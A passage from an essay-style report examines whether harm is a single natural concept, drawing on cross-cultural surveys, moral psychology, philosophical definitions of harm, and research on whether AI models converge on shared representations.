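Jiang and colleagues offer no cultural explanations for the differences because they have no data on why people answered as they did, but they suggest that knowledge matters. Someone who has never heard what anorexia does to the body might see only a thin person in a post about it.

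The design has two other weaknesses for this purpose. A fine reflects what the poster deserves as well as what the victim suffers. The list of posts also came from the rules of companies based mostly in the United States. Participants could judge a listed category harmless but couldn't add a harm that the rules left out, so the survey could easily have missed interesting differences between societies.

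### Insults, rumours and family reputation

Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, in *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023), asked more directly about harm. They surveyed 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands, which they counted as a fourteenth. Participants imagined that someone had spread malicious rumours about them, shared sexual photos of them without permission, insulted them, or sent them malicious messages from fake accounts. For each case, they rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they would be for their psychological wellbeing, personal safety and family's reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment.

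Participants rated sharing sexual photos as the most harmful, with an average of 4.20 across the four measures, compared with 3.42 for rumours, 3.20 for malicious messages and 2.93 for insults. The photos were rated highly harmful in every country, but concern about the other cases varied. Overall averages ranged from 2.79 in the United States to 3.98 in Colombia. Ratings for family reputation differed widely, from 2.73 in the United States to 4.02 in Colombia and 4.09 in India.

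These averages need some caution because people in some countries may simply choose higher numbers, and the researchers recruited participants differently from place to place. They advise readers to trust patterns within countries more than comparisons between any two countries. Country predicted the answers better than gender or any other characteristic they examined. But no characteristic explained more than about 18 percent of the variation in any measure, so people in the same country still disagreed a great deal.

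In the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023), Batool, one of the researchers, explained the concern about reputation by saying that a woman's reputation is closely tied to her family's and that damage to it can lead to divorce, abandonment, house arrest, starvation or even an honour killing. An insult in such a place can leave its target much worse off than the same insult would in Ohio, so a woman in Lahore and a woman in Ohio could give very different ratings while applying the same concept of harm. The two toy villages likewise had different circumstances but the same definition of harm.

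Neither survey shows whether other languages have a word with the same range of meaning as the English "harm". Schoenebeck and colleagues tried asking about physical harm, but the translated phrase confused participants, so the researchers replaced it with "personal safety". The problem may have been the translation, or it may be odd to ask whether a rumour on social media would cause physical harm. Readers of both surveys have to infer what people would call harm from their answers about fines, spending, worry and safety.

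### Condemning an act and seeing harm in it

Evidence from small, remote societies would be more telling, since people there have had less opportunity to absorb their ideas from the same media. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) provides some, but it concerns wrongness rather than harm. The researchers interviewed 237 adults. Five of the seven societies were small-scale, including the Tsimane' and Shuar of South America and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were a Ukrainian village and a pair of cities in California.

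They were challenging a theory of the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that people everywhere distinguish morality from convention. A rule about what to wear to school is a convention, which the school can change. People see rules about harm, rights and justice differently, and think that hitting a child without cause would still be wrong if a teacher permitted it or if it happened in another country. On this view, harm belongs to a core of morality that all societies share.

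The interviewers read out seven short stories in the local language. The acts included stealing a stranger's money, beating a wife without provocation, cheating someone at a market, and spreading a false rumour that a rival is a thief. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. Averaged over the stories, about 95 percent chose one of the two bad ratings. They then rated each act again, supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away. Distance in time or place made the judgements less severe overall in all seven societies, and an authority's approval did so in four.

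Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Depending on the society and the question, between 77 and 98 percent of responses still called the act bad after the change. They defended a narrower version of Turiel's theory, in which people treat a harmful act as universally wrong if they think it involves injustice or violates basic rights. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that they had never predicted reversals, only milder condemnation. Most people didn't change their rating, but among those who did, people who softened it outnumbered people who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one when the act was long ago and eleven to one when it was far away. The two sides largely agree that most people keep condemning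 the act and a minority condemn it somewhat less.

The study's main limitation as evidence about harm is that participants weren't asked about it. The researchers chose acts that they regarded as clear cases of harm or injustice, so participants couldn't say which acts were harmful or how much each victim was harmed. The 95 percent agreement suggests, but doesn't establish, that people in very different societies see the damage in theft and wife-beating. The effect of distance also doesn't show that the concept of harm varies. The owner of a stolen purse loses the same amount of money whether the theft happened last week or three centuries ago. If people judge the older theft less harshly, their judgment of its wrongness must depend on something besides the size of the loss.

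A later comparison of two cities has the same limitation, but it measured people's judgments of an act separately from their explanations of it. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) presented six of the stories to 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. On a nine-point scale where 1 meant extremely bad, the average ratings were almost identical, at 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles. Participants then rated the cause of each act from 1 for the man's character to 9 for his situation, and the averages were 7.06 in Seoul and 3.40 in Los Angeles. People who blamed the situation did not consistently judge the act less wrong in either city. So two groups can agree on how bad an act is and still have quite different models of what caused it.

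### Is harm the whole of morality?

The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that Turiel's core was too small. In his account, harm and rights belong to an ethics of autonomy, and many societies give as much weight to an ethics of community, concerned with duty and social roles, or to an ethics of divinity, concerned with purity and the sacred. In a well-known example, Brahmins in India consider it gravely wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral, while most Americans consider it an ordinary choice of food.

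Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who drew on Shweder's work, proposed moral foundations theory, in which harm is one of several intuitive concerns alongside fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. His most famous evidence comes from people's responses to a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody gets hurt: the siblings both consent, keep it secret and stay on loving terms. Participants still condemned it, and when an interviewer pointed out that there had been no harm, they ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Haidt concluded that something other than concern about harm led them to condemn it, and that people mention harm afterwards to justify a verdict they have already reached.

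Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues think the story was harmless only in the opinion of the people who wrote it. They propose that everyone judges right and wrong with the same mental template, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act seems to fit this template, the more immoral it seems. They call this dyadic morality, because the template has two parties. For example, when people are told that a man deliberately did something to a little girl, described only by a made-up verb, and that she then cried, they conclude that he did wrong without knowing what he did.

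Several findings support their reading of the incest story. When Haidt and two colleagues asked adults in Philadelphia and Brazil about such a case in the early 1990s, 59 percent named someone who would be hurt. More recently, other researchers repeated the experiment and found that participants did not believe the siblings' relationship would have no bad consequences, even after the interviewer tried to persuade them. The Brahmin case also has a victim for people who believe that the son must keep to a vegetarian diet to cleanse his father of the pollution of death, and that his father's soul suffers if he fails.

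Haidt's supporters can reply that people invent these victims after the fact. An article in The Psychologist by proponents of dyadic morality says the main charge against them is this one, that talk of harm is only rhetoric. To answer it, Schein and Gray timed people's judgements and found that participants judged whether acts were harmful at least as quickly as whether they were immoral, taking about 0.6 seconds for murder and 0.85 for gossip. That makes slow, deliberate rationalization unlikely. But it doesn't show that people perceive harm first, because someone who instantly dislikes an act could apply every negative word to it just as quickly.

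Schein and Gray accept that seeing harm makes people condemn an act, and that condemning an act makes them see harm in it. This may well be true, but it complicates the claim that harm is a natural abstraction. If people perceive victims wherever their society has a taboo, then some of what they call harm reflects the taboo rather than any injury. The two influences can't be separated using the incest story, because participants who disliked the act also refused to believe that it was harmless.

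*The Moral Domain*, a chapter in a 2025 handbook of moral psychology, combines Turiel's idea that harm drives moral judgement with the view from Haidt's side that this judgement is intuitive and varies with culture. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, similarly argue that perceptions of harm are built from universal elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but depend on the cultural context. For this report, whether morality includes anything besides harm matters less than whether harm is the same concept in each society.

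### Does a shared template make a shared concept?

Unlike the everyday concept of harm, the dyadic template requires an intentional agent. A man who falls off a ladder has been harmed in the everyday sense, but the case doesn't fit the template because nobody did it to him. Even if everyone had the template, they would share a concept of wrongdoing, with harm as one of its parts.

The requirement of intention may not be universal either. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a Cognition and Culture post, quotes a *PNAS* study's conclusion that the role of intentions in moral judgement varies across cultures, but criticizes the study for gathering too little ethnographic detail to be of much use. If the conclusion holds, it affects the agent's role in the template but doesn't settle whether people agree about damage to the victim.

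People can live in the same society, use the same template for harm, and still disagree about who can be a victim. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives made different assumptions about how vulnerable the environment, people whom society treats as outsiders, the powerful, and the divine are to harm and mistreatment. These assumptions predicted participants' moral judgements and charitable behaviour, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did.

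The hardest part is damage, because the template doesn't define it. Schein and Gray let damage include physical destruction, mental suffering and spiritual defilement, so the template can fit almost any moral code. That flexibility helps to explain moral disagreement, but it also means that the universal part does little to determine which events count as damage.

The concept of harm may work like the concept of poison or like that of a weed. People in different regions disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous, but they share the concept of poison and could settle their disagreements by finding out what each mushroom does to the body. Gardeners also share a rough definition of a weed, "a plant growing where I don't want it", but one gardener pulls up daisies and another plants them, and botany wouldn't show that either is mistaken. If harm is like poison, societies count different things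 as harm mostly because their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. If it is like a weed, some of these differences would remain after everyone had agreed on the facts.

Some of the evidence fits the comparison with poison. Concern about insults makes sense where insults lead to house arrest, and concern about the son's dinner makes sense to anyone who thinks it will torment his father. Turiel similarly attributed many apparent moral differences to different assumptions about how the world works. A system with a better world model than ours would have its own view of what insults lead to and whether souls suffer, so it could correct people's mistakes about what is harmful while keeping their concept of harm.

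But a family may regard the loss of its honour as damage in itself, even if nobody loses a job or a marriage over it. Another family may find this absurd. The two families could agree on every event, past and future, and still disagree about whether any harm was done. This looks much more like the weed case, and it leaves several human concepts of harm that a machine could learn.

Existing surveys can't show how common each kind of disagreement is. Researchers could ask people in each country what they expect to happen after a rumour or an insult, as well as how harmful they think it is, and then compare participants from different countries who expect the same consequences. If the national differences in perceived harm disappeared among those participants, that would suggest that people share one concept of harm but expect different consequences. If large differences remained, that would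 suggest different concepts, or at least different views about what makes a life worse. Schoenebeck and colleagues come fairly close to this test by separating worries about safety from worries about reputation, but they did not ask how likely participants thought any particular consequence was.

Even if different societies largely agreed on what counts as harm, the cases they agreed on might have nothing in common except that people dislike them. Whether they share anything more is a question for philosophers as much as survey researchers. How AI models treat harm in different languages is a separate question, because companies' rules also affect the models' answers.

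### How the boundaries have moved

What people count as harm also changes within a single society. In the nineteenth century, the American doctor John Harvey Kellogg quoted with approval a claim that masturbation had done humanity more damage than plague, war or smallpox. Hardly any doctor would agree today. This change fits the comparison with poison, because Kellogg endorsed a claim about health that evidence could refute. It also fits Schein and Gray's suggestion that people who already condemn an act tend to find harm in it.

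In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam gave the name "concept creep" to the widening of psychologists' ideas about harm and pathology. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He distinguished widening to include new kinds of case from widening to include milder ones. Bullying, for instance, once referred mainly to repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Researchers later applied the term to adults at work and to online messages, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition and intent. The concept of abuse expanded to include emotional cruelty and neglect as well as physical and sexual acts.

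People can apply a concept to more cases without changing the concept itself. If researchers find that neglect stunts a child's development as badly as beatings do, people who start to call neglect harmful have learned a fact about children. But if people start to call a single rude email bullying, without any new evidence about what rude emails do, they have probably lowered the threshold for bullying. Haslam's examples seem to include both processes, which are often hard to tell apart. He also tracked the vocabulary of academic psychology, which may have changed faster than everyday speech, and chose concepts narrower than harm itself.

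Speech raises the same difficulty today. In 2026, Pratt and colleagues published the *Words Can Harm Scale*, a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person believes that speech can be harmful. A high scorer and a low scorer might disagree about the psychological effects of hearing a slur, which researchers can study. Or they might agree that it causes an hour of distress but disagree about whether that is enough to count as harm.

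## Is there one thing in the world that the word harm picks out?

Philosophers have tried to settle disputes over what counts as harm by defining it, but no definition has won general acceptance. Harm may be a real feature of the world that is hard to define, as life and disease are. Or the word may cover several different things that a mind with no knowledge of English would not group together.

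### Five candidates

An event could harm someone in at least five senses:

- *Bodily damage*: it injures the person's body or stops part of it from working.
- *Felt suffering*: it causes the person pain or distress.
- *Frustrated preference*: it prevents something the person wants, whether or not the person ever finds out.
- *Being worse off than otherwise*: the person's life as a whole would have gone better if the event had not happened.
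- *Violated right*: it infringes a claim that the person has on others, such as the claim that they keep out of her house.

An ordinary stabbing is a harm in all five senses, so people rarely need to say which one they mean. In less ordinary cases, such as the following, an event is a harm in some senses but not in others. A man painlessly kills a sleeping woman who had many good years ahead of her. A surgeon saves a consenting patient's life by amputating his leg. A woman's closest friend betrays her, and she never discovers it or feels any effect. A stranger enters an empty house whose owner has refused to let anyone in, turns off a tap that was about to flood it, and leaves unnoticed. An employee loses her job to a rival who competed for it fairly.

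| Case | Bodily damage | Felt suffering | Frustrated preference | Worse off than otherwise | Violated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless killing in sleep | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Life-saving amputation with consent | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Betrayal never discovered | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Unwanted trespass that helps the owner | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
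| Job lost to a fair rival | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The amputation is disputed because the patient wants to keep his leg but wants to live even more. Whether the betrayed woman is worse off depends on whether anything besides experience can make a life better or worse. People also disagree about whether friends have a right to loyalty or only a reasonable hope of it.

For any two senses in the table, at least one case is clearly a harm in one sense and clearly not in the other. Every case is a harm in at least one sense and not in another, so someone who asks whether the trespasser harmed the owner has to say which sense they mean before anyone can answer.

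### Bradley's case for dropping the concept

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that moral theory should stop using the concept of harm. He proposed seven requirements for a good definition, and Rabenberg finds five of them unobjectionable in *Harm* (2015). One requirement is that a definition fit the data, so that killing someone normally counts as harming her. Another is that it explain what all harms have in common.

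The most popular definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, is that someone is harmed when they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Accounts of this kind were still dominant in July 2026, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which summarizes a new criticism by Adam Wingårdh. One of Bradley's objections is that the definition counts too many things as harm. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

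The definition also seems to leave out some harms. In an example from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without this attack, so by the counterfactual definition it didn't harm him.

The main alternative is that an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. This leaves open what makes a state bad. If the state has to be bad in itself, as pain is, then a painless killing is harmless. If it only has to be worse than the person's earlier state, the definition misses some harms. For example, a mother might give her sick son, who is about to recover, a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. She has obviously harmed him, even though he is no worse off than he was before.

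Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should abandon the concept, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. He wanted theorists to state their claims in other terms, for instance by saying that an act caused pain or cut a life short. He also suspected that people's judgements about harm are unreliable because they are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Schein and Gray found the same tendency.

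### Attempts to save it

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual definition by accepting the result Bradley found implausible. If someone steals the medicine you are bringing to a dying woman, the thief harms her by preventing a benefit. In the same way, the Joker harms Robin a little by preventing him from getting the clubs. The Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, and an action is harmful because of its effect on Robin, so if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too. Hanna suspects many people resist this conclusion because they moralize harm, and Batman did nothing wrong. He and Bradley agree that a boulder harms the person it lands on equally whether it fell by itself or someone pushed it. That seems correct, and it counts against defining harm as the violation of a right.

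Abandoning the word "harm" would be awkward for lawmakers. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. They try to repair the definition with a causal model, a set of variables and equations describing how the variables depend on each other. They test whether an event caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have been different without the event, while allowing some other variables to stay at their actual values.

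One of their examples is a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it. Without the bomb, the rebels would have killed the same people, so the bomb did them no harm by the simple counterfactual test. But in fact the rebels killed nobody. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default level of well-being.

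Whether something counts as harm depends a lot on the default, the outcome it is compared with. Suppose that an AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have noticed, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened under a doctor, and says that the patient was harmed. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about, and they treat disputes over euthanasia in the same way. However, it also suggests that the facts alone don't determine what counts as harm. Two minds could share an entire causal model and still apply the word to different events because they used different defaults.

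Johansson and Risberg define harming someone more simply, as adversely affecting her well-being. They don't define "adversely affect", but argue that people understand it well enough from other contexts, such as the effect of a stock market crash on the economy. Their definition counts the tear gas as a harm, because it is bad for Batman whatever the Joker would have done instead. In another case, an all-knowing being believes that Robin is in pain. Their definition doesn't count this belief as a harm, because it is only a sign of the pain and has no effect on him. By the counterfactual definition the belief does harm him, because he would not have been in pain if the being had not believed it.

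They also deny that harm is a jumble. Murder includes poisoning people, pushing them out of aeroplanes and locking them up without water, but these are all ways of wrongfully killing someone. Similarly, they argue, different harms are all ways of making someone's life worse. The comparison is only partly fair, because all murders involve a death, while the common element in harm has to be its effect on well-being. Anyone who asks what well-being consists of soon gets back to felt suffering, frustrated preferences and the rest. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, includes both the loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being in the definition, and argues that the account is still unified.

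Johansson and Risberg add that a concept can matter in ethics without matching any fundamental division in the world. Pain would be just as bad for the person who feels it even if it explained nothing in metaphysics. This is a good reply to Bradley's complaint about moral theory. It gives less support to the claim that harm is a natural abstraction, because a natural abstraction has to be useful for prediction, and a concept could be indispensable in ethics without being so.

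### Injury, pain and avoidance in animals

A concept can pick out something real without having a neat definition. For example, no list of visible features fits all tigers and nothing else, since a tiger can be born white or lose a leg. Richard Boyd proposed that many real kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because underlying causes keep them together. A member of the kind can lack a few of the properties. According to Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, philosophers of biology received this account enthusiastically. Boyd (1991) was partly a reply to Ian Hacking, who questioned whether property clusters and social categories should count as natural kinds.

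Harm to animals looks like a good candidate for a cluster. When a dog breaks its leg, nerves near the break usually send signals that cause pain. The pain makes the dog keep its weight off the leg and avoid whatever hurt it, and the dog runs badly until the bone heals. Natural selection explains why these things go together, because animals that ignored their injuries tended to leave fewer descendants. A vet can infer the injury from the swelling, the limp or the yelp. These are the kind of separate traces that made injury nearly a natural latent in the toy village.

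*Of Goodness and Healthiness* contains a related argument about health. A living thing needs some degree of health to be alive, so we can be as confident that health is real as we are that life is. Even a mind with no interest in ethics would find the concept of health useful for making predictions, such as which gazelle a lion will catch.

This is the best case for harm as a real kind, but it covers only some of what people call harm. Damage, pain and lost function are at the centre of the cluster, and in a wild animal they usually also lead to frustrated wants and a worse life. Violated rights have no obvious place in the cluster, and an undiscovered betrayal produces none of its usual signs. The causes that make these features occur together also do so only in certain conditions. An anaesthetic can prevent pain from damage, and a good surgeon can damage a body to restore its function.

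It is even less clear how to apply the cluster to something that didn't evolve. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its Claude models, though it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported that month in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*.

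If harm means felt suffering, the dispute is a factual one about whether these models feel anything. If frustrated preferences are enough, cruelty might harm a model that consistently tried to end abusive conversations, even if it felt nothing. In a dog, such avoidance is good evidence of pain because we know how the two are connected. A language model could have learned the same behaviour from human writing, so in its case the behaviour is much weaker evidence of pain.

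Boyd also suggested that moral words work like the names of natural kinds. People used "water" to refer to H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O was what filled their lakes and cups. Perhaps "good" also refers to some natural property that people have been in contact with all along. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment, which is the subject of Geirsson's *Moral Twin Earth*.

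To adapt it to harm, we can imagine a planet where people use the word "harm" much as we do, to assign blame and decide what to forbid, but where their use of it tracks violated rights and ours tracks lost well-being. If "harm" worked like "water", we would say they were talking about something else, and an argument with them about the helpful trespasser would rest on a mistranslation. It seems more natural to say that we disagree with them about what is harmful. If so, a word means "harm" partly because of what people use it to do. This is a problem for a theory of the word, but not for the cluster, which people from either planet could discover by studying dogs.

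### Patterns that only insiders can see

In 1981 John McDowell raised a more radical possibility about evaluative concepts, the ones we use to judge things as good or bad. Most philosophers accept that two events can't differ in value without differing in some other way, so if one of two identical punches was harmful, the other was too. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a common pattern among the things a concept covers. If someone listed every harmful event in purely physical terms, an outsider might see nothing they had in common. Only people who shared the concerns behind the concept would know which new events to add.

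Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*. Many connect it with "thick" concepts such as cruelty, which seem to both describe and evaluate. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks such concepts can't be reduced to a description plus an evaluation must accept that they are shapeless.

McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, could find no direct argument for it in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he had seen anyone explicitly defend was that it may be true for all we know. He also argues that it wouldn't be unique to values. Pains may have no physical pattern in common either, since very different nervous systems could produce them, but pain could still be an excellent concept for predicting what animals do. So even if harm has no pattern in terms of atoms or tissues, it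 might have one in terms of pains, goals and plans, which any good model of people would need anyway.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the shapelessness thesis in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). According to Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), they argue that people meet only a finite number of examples of a concept, yet apply it to new cases and mostly agree with each other. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that people have picked up. This common feature may be enormously complex, and it could be a list of alternatives. For example, perhaps every game has a winner, takes skill or is amusing.

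One objection Tsu collects, from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has managed to state one even for games. But people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Machine learning further weakens Garfield's objection, because a network that recognizes cats has learned a pattern that nobody could write down in a useful form. Weinberger (2024), in *The Rise of Particulars*, describes machine learning as a powerful form of generalization very different from universal laws or ethical principles.

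Other objections come from research on how people think. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they rely on features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Both accounts might well be true of harm, with a broken arm as a typical case and an undiscovered betrayal as an atypical one. But resemblance to typical cases is also a pattern that a learner can pick up from a limited number of examples. These findings therefore count against a single feature shared by all harms, but they leave the argument from finite learning mostly intact.

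McDowell's own view, that the similarity between the cases may lie in how people respond to them, is harder to answer. Tsu's example is an elderly Chinese man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents, which people in his culture recognize as filial piety. A foreigner could watch him several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not know why they count as piety.

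Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that it would be incredible for people to apply a word so consistently to things that had nothing in common. Tsu replies with the example of jade, a word people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. A geologist who had never seen a jade carving or necklace would have little reason to group them. So the fact that people learn "harm" from a few examples may show only that there is a pattern recognizable to learners who already respond to events much as their teachers do.

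### What a system could learn from human text

Large language models are an interesting test of both positions because they learn from vast amounts of human writing but have never been injured or robbed, and presumably don't share the concerns of the people who wrote it.

The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that language models would learn human values. Values guide most of how people treat each other and are often what they talk about, so a model needs them to predict internet text accurately. "Betrayal" and "fairness" would be useful to it in the same way as "trees". The writer can't imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict people as well. The post claims only that models will learn these concepts about as well as people have, not that the concepts are well defined.

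This argument is convincing within its scope. Suppose a character in a novel discovers that his brother has secretly sold the family home. To predict the next page, a model has to assign high probability to anger, grief and demands for money, and a concept like harm or betrayal is an efficient way to do this. Chatbots also usually give sensible answers when asked whether a newly invented case involves harm. Jackson, Pettit and Smith were therefore probably right that there is a pattern to learn. This success would be hard to explain if mastering the concept required caring about what people care about.

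But McDowell's supporters could reply that the model was never really an outsider. It was trained on millions of descriptions of how people react to events, and it may have learned to predict the reactions without finding anything the events have in common. The foreigner could learn about filial piety in the same way, by asking the neighbours about every dance. In the toy village, too, harm became natural once the evidence consisted of verdicts from two judges who followed the same rule.

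Testing whether a system could discover harm unaided would require training it on records that contain no judgments about what is harmful, such as videos of animals, medical scans and accident data. The system would very likely form a concept of bodily damage. It would probably attribute goals to people and animals to predict their behavior, which would let it represent frustrated preferences. It might also represent suffering, at least as whatever links injury to avoidance.

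The other two senses would be harder. The system could work out what would have happened otherwise, but it would need a scale to judge which outcome was worse, and the data would contain several candidates, including years lived, wealth and number of offspring. It would come across rights only as rules that people enforce. Even if it represented all five senses, there is no obvious reason it would combine them into one concept. Success with human text can't show whether it would, because people already use one word for all five.

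The human grouping might also be a rough version of a better one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider the possibility that people's moral beliefs contain "parochial categories that only approximate the moral joints". In that case, an AI system that adopted human values would have slightly mistaken values, but the results might still be tolerable. This assumes that morality has joints, meaning real divisions that don't depend on what anyone thinks, which many philosophers deny.

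### Does anyone need to specify harm completely?

Young's argument that nobody can completely specify harm takes the form of a theorem. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specification. H(O) is the entropy of the true classification, and I(O; I) is the number of bits that the specification shares with it. According to the theorem,

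I(O; I) < H(O),

so a specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. The proof is short. The truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine the truth completely, which is a contradiction.

The weak point is the word "external". Normally, it would mean that writing a specification doesn't make anything harmful or harmless, which doesn't imply that the specification must miss something. Whether a number is even is also independent of anyone's rules, yet the rule "the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" is always right. For a random whole number from 1 to 100, the true classification has an entropy of 1 bit, and the rule captures all of it. In general, I(O; I) is H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once we know I. The theorem is therefore true exactly when some uncertainty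 remains, and the proof assumes that it does.

Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about which cases are harmful. In an invented example with 1,000 decisions about which patients to treat first, H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits of that. But H(O) is an entropy, which can be high even when people don't disagree. If everyone agreed about every case and half the cases were harmful, H(O) would be 1 bit.

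A separate argument about ambiguity is more persuasive. Young defines the *semantic entropy* of a concept as the entropy of its possible meanings. For example, if "harm" were equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy would be about 1.58 bits. A doctor told to minimize harm may have to choose between treating one patient with a severe injury and five with moderate ones. Even if she could predict every outcome perfectly, she couldn't work out from that instruction whom to treat.

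The five senses of harm show that ambiguity is a real obstacle, but it is also a problem for the theorem, because a word with several meanings has no single true classification that a specification could fail to match. Someone could specify each meaning separately, but would then have to find out which one people meant.

Young also conjectures that no finite learning process can produce a complete model of an ambiguous concept, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, under that theorem no learning method beats any other on new cases when we average over every rule the data could conceivably follow. But in the real world these rules aren't equally likely, and learners, like the babies learning "apple", may already favour the right ones. The theorem doesn't show whether a machine would favour the right rule for harm.

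People learn many concepts that nobody has fully specified. Children learn to recognize games and their friends' faces without a complete definition of either. So even if Young is right that nobody can fully specify harm, a system might still learn it from examples, though it would probably make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, as people do. Young advises that AI systems keep track of their uncertainty about harm and be careful when that uncertainty is high, which is sensible with or without the theorem. Young also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. That fits the evidence from animals, where a broken leg leaves many signs that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

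## Do AI models come to represent the world alike as they grow more capable?

Two systems that both learn a concept of harm from examples may not learn the same one. Separately trained networks do seem to represent things in similar ways, which Wentworth and Lorell counted as an encouraging sign for their theory. Since 2024 researchers have been measuring how similar those representations are, and they disagree about what the measurements mean. These studies don't look at harm in particular, but if capable models were converging on one way of representing the world, a concept found in one would probably turn up in the others.

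### Comparing pictures with captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training goal and type of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the structure of the world behind both.

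The first test compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that could do more of the visual tasks in a standard set represented the photographs more similarly, while the weaker models differed from one another in many ways.

A harder test compared vision models with language models. These can't take the same input, so the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia together with their captions. For a picture of a harbour, say, they found the ten other pictures whose representations were closest to it in the vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to the harbour's caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten items were the same. Two in common gives a score of 0.2 for the harbour. The overall score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average over all items:

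overlap = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours per item, and A(i) and B(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models. Language models that were better at predicting web text had neighbours that more closely matched those in the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

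They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealized learner, which represents two observations as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Apart from a constant, the similarity it learns is

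log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If smoke and fire each appear in 1 percent of scenes, and appear together in 0.5 percent, the ratio inside the brackets is 50. A learner that saw photographs and one that read descriptions would both arrive at 50 if every photograph and description captured its scene completely, but real captions leave out nearly everything. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. They give the example of a belief in free speech, which is easy to write down but hard to photograph.

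### How unrelated models can look alike

To interpret such scores, we need to know what two unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked this out for several measures of similarity and found that some inflate the scores of large models.

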